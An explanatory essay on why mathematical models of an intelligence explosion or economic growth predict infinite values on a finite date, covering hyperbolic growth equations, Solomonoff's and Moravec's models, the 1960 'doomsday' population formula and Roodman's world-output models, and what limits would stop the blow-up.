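# Why singularity models predict infinite intelligence or output, and what would stop it

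## What "singularity" means and which claim is at issue

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people, or technical progress that speeds itself up, rapidly transform human life. People have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and some have built mathematical models of it. In these models, a quantity such as the capability of AI systems or the output of the world economy speeds up its own growth. In many of them, the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, perhaps only a few years after the starting point.

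Hardly anyone who works with the models expects intelligence or output to become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he is not sure whether anybody in the field believes it will happen. The equations still predict infinity, but the word "singularity" makes this prediction hard to discuss because most people use the word to mean something else.

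### Three meanings of one word

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because prediction fails beyond it. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected technology to produce such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), explained the reasoning using chess. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play at its level, and in the same way nobody can work out what a much cleverer mind will do without being that clever.

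This does not involve infinity. Explaining his choice of word in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property fails, such as the tip of a cone, and "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

The older phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded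 that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. As Ord notes, Good implies but does not state that the new machines would go on to design still better ones.

Good (1962) sketched an earlier version. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and a little more on one with that of the baby Newton. Researchers would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He suggested that an "explosive development in science" would follow.

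Neither version implies infinity. Good did not specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each redesign would take. Suppose the first redesign adds 100 points of ability, the next 50, the next 25, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 200 points. Later definitions of the intelligence explosion don't require infinite intelligence either. In *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) defines it as a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Muehlhauser (2012) requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". The most recent definition, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of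 advances into months or less.

In a growth model, a mathematical singularity is a point at which the modeled quantity becomes infinite. On a graph, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a line it approaches but never crosses. The date at which this happens is the blow-up date, which Ord writes as t*. The quantity passes every finite level before t*, and the model gives no finite value at t*. Chalmers (2010) calls this the "very strict sense" of "singularity", and it is the only one of the three meanings that entails infinity.

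The three need not occur together. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. Observers barely notice the early progress, so when the line crosses the narrow band of human ability, superhuman machines seem to arrive suddenly, even though growth never accelerates or becomes infinite. The paper also reviews a model of prices in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn. Under some settings the prices behave chaotically, and small errors in the starting data grow until forecasts are worthless, although no superintelligence is involved. A model with a blow-up date t* is, if anything, predictable, since it gives an exact value for every moment before t*.

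Writers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. Vinge described his point of failed prediction as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", though exponential growth does not reach infinity at any finite date, as the table below illustrates. He also quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann speaking of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity settles towards no value, finite or infinite, but Ulam's paraphrase used the term for a point past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In his Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the different ideas into "Singularity paste", and some of these ideas do contradict each other. Anyone who extends the past trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of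 smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the view that nobody can predict what such minds will do and the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress runs much faster than the old trend once machines do the work.

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One was "infinite progress", of which he wrote, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". His one possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who helped make the word famous, rejected the idea of a mathematical singularity. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Sandberg thinks people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one.

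### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its percentage rate stays constant. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. Four quantities that all start at 1 show how these kinds of growth differ and what is special about a blow-up date.

| Years from start | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential, no blow-up date (multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 ...) | Superexponential, with blow-up date (6 divided by the years left until year 6) |
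|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | infinite |

The yearly growth rate in the last column climbs from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%, so its growth is superexponential throughout. Yet after five years it has only caught up with the linear column and is less than a hundredth of the fourth. Almost all of its growth comes at the end. It reaches 12 half a year before the blow-up date and passes 5,040 about ten hours before. The fourth column is larger for nearly the whole period, but it never becomes infinite.

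So a rising percentage growth rate does not by itself imply a blow-up date. Ord thinks that economics-inspired models of AI progress have obscured this. Most of them make the speed of growth proportional to some power of the quantity, and every superexponential curve in that family reaches infinity on a finite date. Such curves are called hyperbolic, and the last column is the simplest example. But suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month. The measure would be enormous within a few years but finite on every date, although a reader of those models might take the first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

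### Feedback loops and the quantity that grows

The usual explanation for a rising percentage rate is a feedback loop, in which the result of a process becomes one of its causes. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. The resulting howl can't become infinitely loud, because the amplifier has a maximum output.

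Chan and colleagues describe the loop in AI research in similar terms. AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Such loops are common, and not all are explosive. Chan and colleagues mention that better computer chips have long run better tools for designing chips. Whether a loop is explosive depends on how strongly it responds. If doubling the growing quantity exactly doubles the amount it gains per year, growth is exponential. If doubling it less than doubles the yearly gain, the percentage growth rate falls over time, even with feedback. The rate rises only if doubling the quantity more than doubles the gain.

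Modellers usually write A for the growing quantity, but they use it to mean different things. The most ambitious choice is intelligence itself, but researchers do not agree on what to measure or how to quantify it. Many modellers therefore choose the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computation. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Ord remarks that such a model describes a "labour explosion" and does not model the intelligence explosion itself. Chan and colleagues use a broader measure, "software quality", which covers both doing the same tasks more efficiently and doing tasks that earlier systems could not do, and they say it is unclear how to weigh the two against each other. Economists who study long-run growth use A for productivity or the stock of useful ideas, and treat economic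 output as a separate quantity that depends on it.

Infinite efficiency and infinite output are different claims. If efficiency became infinite, a single chip could supply unlimited artificial labour, though each artificial worker might be no cleverer than before. If output became infinite, the economy would produce an unlimited quantity of goods and services. A model may predict one without the other, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out the other.

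### Unlimited, infinite and very large

Writers on the singularity also run together three claims about how far growth can go.

The weakest claim in practice is that growth has no upper limit, given endless time. Even very slow growth can satisfy it. A quantity that gains 1 in the first year, a half in the second, a third in the third and so on will eventually pass any level, but after twelve thousand years it will still not have reached 10.

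A very different claim is that a quantity becomes infinite on a finite date, t*. Neither sceptics nor believers can support their case by appealing to endless time, because the model puts the entire infinite increase before t*.

The claim that growth will be very large requires neither. Economists call growth explosive when world output rises far faster than it ever has, and they often set the threshold at 30% a year. An economy that grew at that rate for fifty years would end up about half a million times its original size. Even if it then stopped growing for good, those fifty years would still be the most important economic event in history.

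Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Sandberg points out that since nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Anything that needs space or raw materials in proportion to its size must therefore eventually slow to roughly cubic growth. This rules out both infinite output of such things on a finite date and exponential growth for ever. It does not set an upper limit, because cubic growth has none if time does not run out. It also has little bearing on whether output could grow a thousandfold this century.

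Most people who write about an intelligence explosion claim only that growth will be very large, but many of them support the claim with equations whose solutions become infinite on a finite date. Chan and colleagues use such an equation to estimate how fast AI progress could accelerate, but write that such models break down in the limit because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. This may be a reasonable way to use a model, but it leaves three things to explain. The first is where in the equations the infinity comes from, and how much of it depends on a convenient choice of formula. The second is what would happen instead in a real laboratory or economy, and how high growth would get first. The third is why forecasters think they can discard the end of the curve and still trust the part that leads up to it.

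## How a feedback loop reaches infinity on a finite date

Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, until AI systems running on those computers take over all of the engineering. The next doubling still takes two years. The AI engineers then run twice as fast, so they finish the following doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... years, which approaches 4 without passing it. The 27th doubling takes less than a second. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computer speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

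Ord credits this example to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), although the series is a later simplification of Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky was using the four-year sum by 1996, in lines quoted in Lorrey's mailing-list post *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996). The post also includes economist Robin Hanson's first objection: "Computer power does not equal smartness."

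The example needs a very strong feedback loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them. With computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, Intel's engineers might have taken seventeen months instead of eighteen to double chip speed again. But if the engineers were software, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster. He called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and said that physics as we know it does not allow infinite computation in a finite time.

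### Solomonoff's own model

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, asked how long machines would take to go from matching the world's computer scientists to far surpassing them. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

His model has two variables, which both start at 1: c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. People spend money on new machines at a constant rate R, so c grows by Rx a year. A larger community improves computers faster, so the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. This rate is ac, where a is about 0.173, the value that makes x double every four years when c is 1.

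Dividing one growth equation by the other shows that x rises with the square of c, and substituting this back gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, doubling the community roughly quadruples its yearly growth. Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite for any positive R, after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving his equation again gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. An R of 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting prices, to buy machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff thought 0.1 was realistic, which would mean spending ten million dollars a year when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost a hundred million. Spending never has to rise, because falling prices and the growing community are enough to make c infinite.

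He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weak assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but thought a community a hundred times larger was very likely within the eleven years.

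That reading of the model is less cautious than it sounds. With R at 0.1, c reaches only about 11.5 one year before the blow-up date and passes 100 about six weeks before it. If the equation stopped holding a year before that date, most of his hundredfold increase would not have happened.

### Solving the standard equation

Most later models use a single equation,

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the growing quantity, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly the loop responds. To solve it, move everything involving A to one side and add up the small changes on both sides from the starting level A₀. If p is exactly 1, the result is ordinary exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt). For any other p,

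A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises by a fixed amount every year and never becomes infinite. A grows no faster than some power of time. It grows linearly if p is 0, roughly with the square of time if p is 0.5, and roughly with the tenth power if p is 0.9. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

If p is above 1, then 1 − p is negative, so the left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A. Because the right-hand side falls by a fixed amount every year, it reaches zero on a finite date. The left-hand side can only approach zero if A grows without limit, so A goes to infinity as that date approaches.

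Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the blow-up date. It is simplest to write it using the starting growth rate g, which equals kA₀^(p−1):

t* = 1/(g(p − 1))

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives an equivalent expression for the latest possible blow-up date of any system that always grows at least as fast as the equation requires.

If p is 2, a quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year blows up after 1/0.03 years, or about 33 years. It doubles in the first 17 years and reaches ten times its starting level after 30, when it is growing at 30% a year. It reaches a hundred times its starting level after 33 years, four months before the blow-up date. Steady exponential growth at 3% would have multiplied it by only 2.7 over the whole period.

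The blow-up date depends heavily on p.

| Growth exponent p | Years to infinity, starting at 3% a year | Multiple of starting level halfway to that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 333 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 4 |
| 2 | 33 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.4 |

The higher p is, the sooner the curve becomes infinite and the more of its growth happens at the very end. When p is close to 1, the curve is hard to tell from an exponential for a long time. When the p = 2 curve becomes infinite, a little over 33 years from the start, A has grown by a factor of 2.9 on the p = 1.1 curve, compared with 2.7 on an exponential.

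The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then tried exponents closer to 1. The singularity moved further into the future each time, but he wrote that it "never actually goes away" until the exponent is exactly 1.

When p is above 1, growth reaches infinity on a finite date because each doubling takes a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the time the previous one took, and infinitely many such times add up to a finite total. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in this section's four-year example. With p = 1.1, each takes about 93% as long, and the total is still finite. With p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many of them take for ever.

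### The general test

Nothing requires growth to follow a power of A. Let f(A) stand for the speed of growth at each level A, whatever its formula. At that speed, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the blow-up date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite on that date if the integral converges, meaning that the total stays finite. Otherwise, A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero at every level of A, because A cannot pass a level where its growth stops.

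Jafari and colleagues trace the test to work by the mathematician Osgood. They also use it to propose controls, such as power caps and limits on computing throughput, that are meant to keep the integral infinite and so rule out a blow-up.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a finite date. An example is dA/dt = A log A, using natural logarithms and starting with A above 1. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. If u = log A, the equation becomes du/dt = u, which is exponential growth, so u is finite on every date, and A is too. A grows as a double exponential, which is an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

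A can stay finite and still grow very fast. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in under six years. Its doublings get shorter, but the hundredth still takes about a hundredth of a year and the thousandth about a thousandth. The sum of these times grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity on a finite date.

Squaring the logarithm changes the outcome. If dA/dt = A(log A)², then du/dt = u², which is the standard equation with p = 2, and u becomes infinite on a finite date. These rows from Ord's table of growth rates show where the border lies:

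| Speed of growth, f(A) | A over time, roughly | Blow-up date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

A curve's blow-up date can be a poor guide to the rest of the curve, as the last row shows. With f(A) = e^A and time in years, A is still only about 21 a billionth of a year before the blow-up.

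### Moravec's models and Kurzweil's objection

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) finds the same border between exponential growth and infinity by modeling how knowledge and computers improve each other. It assumes that every addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers produce the knowledge instead, W grows at a rate equal to V, so dV/dt = V² and speed becomes infinite on a finite date. Speed still becomes infinite if human researchers keep working alongside the computers.

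Moravec thought the link between knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic". He had assumed that separate inventions, such as a better algorithm and a better circuit, multiply each other's benefits. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of it takes more computation. So he weakened the link. If total computing power rises only with the square of knowledge, because the number of computers and the power of each both rise in proportion to knowledge, growth still reaches infinity on a finite date. If computing power rises only in direct proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. In 2003 he tried formulas between these two cases and found one that gives double-exponential growth, along with a series of faster ones that also stay finite.

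Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge discussed the equations that year. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil found it hard to justify theoretically an exponent above 1 for the growth of knowledge. He preferred n log n, and used the internet as his example. He argued that doubling the number of users, n, doubles the number of people the network serves but makes it only slightly more valuable to each of them, in line with log n. The total value is then n log n, not the n² of Metcalfe's law, a popular rule for the value of networks. Kurzweil thought historical data might support a double exponential. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

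This objection does not support the formula he chose, because finite resources rule out endless growth under A log A as well as under A². A log A produces a double exponential, which soon passes 10^80 times today's knowledge, and a finite world cannot hold that much for long. Both equations must eventually fail, and the objection gives no reason to think that one describes the years before the failure better than the other.

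The internet argument is more useful, though it concerns the value of a network, and applying it to the speed of research takes a further step. Ord arrived at a similar argument independently. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity grows in proportion to log A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord concedes that the range of formulas between exponential growth and a blow-up is narrow. If ideas get harder to find, or researchers duplicate one another's work, growth could easily fall outside that range.

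Kurzweil had derived a double exponential in a different way in 2001. In his model, knowledge speeds up its own growth, and researchers' computing resources grow exponentially for outside reasons. Sandberg asks why those resources should not grow with knowledge too, since a more knowledgeable economy could afford more computers. If they grew in proportion to knowledge, the speed of progress would rise with the square of knowledge, and knowledge would again become infinite on a finite date. Kurzweil's model avoids this only because it leaves out the effect of knowledge on computing resources.

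Some economists have also excluded the infinity by their choice of formula. Sandberg describes a growth model in which they required knowledge to stay finite on every future date and to be zero only in the infinitely distant past. Knowledge becomes infinite on a finite future date if p is above 1, and starts from zero on a finite past date if p is below 1. Only p = 1 satisfies both requirements, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that nobody needs such a simplified model to hold for all time. Without that requirement, the argument no longer shows that p must be exactly 1.

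### Why a finite stretch of data cannot settle it

Growth data cover only the levels that A has already reached. Every formula gives a finite time for A to pass through those levels, so whether the blow-up integral converges depends entirely on how fast A grows at higher levels.

Suppose that in the earlier case, with 3% starting growth and p = 2, measurements fit the model perfectly until A has grown a thousandfold, about twelve days before the predicted infinity. If the percentage growth rate then stops rising, A grows exponentially and has no blow-up date, even though the entire record up to then fits a hyperbola. Conversely, a quantity could grow at a steady 3% for centuries and then, above some level, begin to grow with p = 1.1. It would then have a blow-up date, even though the earlier record contained no sign of one.

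A pause in growth does not necessarily prevent the loop from reaching infinity on a finite date. Yudkowsky gave the example of engineers running on their own chips, and imagined that chip speeds stagnate until the engineers have done ten more years of work. If they are already running a thousand times faster than people, the pause lasts less than four days in ordinary time. Slow growth at some levels adds to the total time, but the total can still be finite if growth is fast enough later.

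Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They propose using records of computing, power and benchmark scores to estimate the percentage by which capability growth speeds up when capability rises by 1%. In the standard equation this ratio, which economists call an elasticity, equals p at every level, so a reliable value above 1 would imply a blow-up. But their proof of a blow-up requires growth to stay above the curve for some p greater than 1 at every future level, which measurements of past levels cannot establish.

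It would be hard to tell from data whether growth follows A log A, which has no blow-up date, or a power law with p fixed at 1.07, which has one. The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1. It is about 1.07 when A is a million and about 1.06 when A is ten million. To tell the two apart over that tenfold rise, researchers would have to detect a change of 0.01 in a quantity they can measure only roughly.

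Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for a blow-up, and a value below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten each round of improvement.

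## Infinite population and infinite world output in fits to history

For most of two thousand years, world population grew roughly hyperbolically. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated the curve and predicted that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, going by the figure in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

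### The population formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The estimates typically differ from the formula by about 7%. The formula solves the standard equation with a growth exponent p of about 2.01 and a blow-up date of 2026.87.

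The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The population biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

Von Foerster and colleagues justified the formula by arguing that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions against nature instead of competing with each other. A larger population makes a more effective coalition, which reduces dangers and improves living conditions, so births minus deaths per person would rise with the number of people. This reverses the common assumption in biology that crowding slows growth, as it does when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for a fixed supply of food and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues offered the idea as a tentative hypothesis and took the formula's close fit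 as support for it.

They also thought the date was robust. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the years their data covered, but in population they were extrapolating from under 3 billion people to infinity, across levels for which nobody had any data. Extended backward, the formula puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

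It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the prediction. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that von Foerster never said he was joking and defended the article seriously when critics wrote in. Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek argument for controlling population growth before the planet's limits did. The original article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

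### When the population left the curve

The forecast annoyed demographers. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote two years later that it would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Others objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes.

The nine-month objection does rule out an infinite population, but the formula's doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until a year and a half before the blow-up date, when there would already be about 120 billion people. Dorn's objection held up less well, since the population stayed slightly ahead of the formula for three decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two later checks in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead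 of Schedule" in 1987. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, put world population at about 4 billion, compared with 3.7 billion from the formula.

The world's population fell below the formula's prediction about halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. MacEachern dates this to around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had the population above the prediction in 1994. It was clearly below by July 1997, when Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) put it at 5.8 billion. For 2025, the formula gives 131 billion people, as NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) reports, while the United Nations figure is about 8.2 billion.

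| Date | People, formula | People, actual | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | 3.7 billion | 4.0 billion | 2% |
| July 1997 | 6.3 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 72% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion | infinite |

The growth rate showed that the formula was failing before the total did, so anyone who compared only the totals would have seen a successful forecast long after growth had stopped accelerating. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In the formula, the growth rate never stops rising, and it passes 2.1% in about 1980. From then on at the latest, the real population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted, but it was already above the curve and stayed there for about another thirteen years.

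### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues did not spell out how a larger coalition leads to faster population growth. The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller account in 1993. According to Roodman, Kremer built on work by the demographer Ronald Lee and applied ideas about technology to population estimates going back a million years.

In the simplest version of the mechanism, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, such as a better way to grow wheat. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and each idea benefits everyone because any number of people can copy it without using it up. The percentage rate at which technology improves is then proportional to the number of people.

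Better technology in turn increases the population. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. When farming improved, food per person rose for a while, so more children survived. The population then grew until food per person fell back to its old level. So technical progress led mostly to larger populations and did little for living standards.

Together, these imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to the population itself. That gives dN/dt = cN², with c a constant, which is the standard equation with p = 2. The 1960 fit gave p = 2.01, but the early population figures are too rough for this close match to prove much. Roodman quotes the historians McEvedy and Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, joking that they only occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

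The demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones as countries develop, broke this loop. In most of the world, women now have fewer children even though many families are richer than their ancestors. New ideas still raise output, but the extra output now goes into higher living standards instead of more people. According to The Week, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues asked for, although no world authority imposed it. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer, but the United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in 2084 (Cuthbertson, 2026, *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today*).

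A feedback loop could still run through output, because a richer economy can pay for more research whether or not its people have more children.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman studied this possibility at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion at 1990 prices, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

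He first fitted a simple hyperbola, which follows the data well and reaches infinity in 2047. On that curve, world output is $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. These figures imply a growth exponent of about 1.6.

The fit to world output partly repeats the population work. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output before then is roughly the population estimate multiplied by a nearly constant income. Roodman says that the early history of output is mostly the history of population. Only about the last two centuries of the series add much new evidence.

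Roodman then added randomness to the model, because a smooth curve cannot represent shocks such as the Black Death or the fall of Rome, or show how they affect everything that comes after. Models with a random element also handle unevenly spaced data better, and his first two data points are 5,000 years apart and his last two only nine. He hoped, too, that infinity would become one possible outcome among others in the model.

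In the new model, output at each moment changes by the amount its current level predicts, plus a random shock. The shocks build up, so every run gives a different history. Among the first twenty runs, output explodes before 3000 BCE in one and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Across 10,000 runs from the starting point, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

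The model still predicts infinite output. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 100 million, and the median year in which it does is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the chance falls to 1 in 10^69 and the median year becomes 2047, with a 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years.

The figure of 1 in 10^69 is a probability that assumes the model is right. It is so small because output in a model of this kind avoids infinity only if a run of bad luck brings it down towards zero, and by 2019 output was about 46,000 times its starting level. Nothing in the model can make growth level off. Roodman points out that his simulations allow for uncertainty about the model's settings but not about whether it has the right structure. If there is even a one-in-a-hundred chance that growth stops accelerating at some level, that chance matters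 far more than the 1 in 10^69.

### Where the model was surprised

Roodman also tested the model against data he had not used to fit it. To test the figure for 1820, for example, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, ran it forward many times and checked where the real figure ranked among the results. He calls the model "surprised" when the real figure ranks near the top or bottom. If the model were right, the ranks of his 14 test points would be spread evenly from bottom to top.

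Output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulations from Roodman's model. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier acceleration. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough to produce something as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. The four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

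These errors matter more for the forecast than the good overall fit does. If growth were a single smooth process, the model's predictions should not miss three times in a row in one direction and later four times in the other. The record may instead cover several periods in which growth followed different rules. If so, a blow-up date calculated from all of them together does not apply to the current period.

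### Several inputs, and one that runs out

Fitting a curve to a single quantity reveals little about what causes its growth, so Roodman also built models in which output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model uses similar inputs but predicts steady growth, because its labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Solow disliked predictions of infinity within a finite time, joking that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and another to say "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

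When Roodman let the economy invest in technology and labour as well, growth was no longer steady. In his example, an economy starts with 1 unit of each input and produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds 4 units to each input, tripling them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output reaches 1,764.

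The example assumes that an economy can produce more workers by investing, but the demographic transition broke that link. If the number of workers does not respond to output, the feedback loop is weaker, unless machines can do their work. Growth may still explode, depending on how much labour matters to production. Roodman makes the general point that inputs growing at a fixed rate can hold back the whole system if they are important enough.

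He next added natural resources, which sunlight slowly renews and economic activity uses up. They start out plentiful, which at first speeds growth so much that the explosion comes a thousand years sooner. But the booming economy uses up resources faster than they recover, and output collapses with them almost immediately after the explosion.

Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic and says it leaves out how people would respond. A real economy could switch to cleaner energy, but the simulated one always does the same environmental harm per unit of output. The result is still useful because the same feedback produces the acceleration seen in history and then a crash instead of an endless climb. Roodman concludes that an infinity in the simpler model is not a good enough reason to reject accelerating growth models as a group.

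### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. Like Solomonoff, he thinks the equations stop holding before that point, because some factor that was once negligible becomes important. One candidate is the time it takes to adopt innovations. In his equations, every innovation spreads around the world instantly. With delays, output would become very large instead of infinite.

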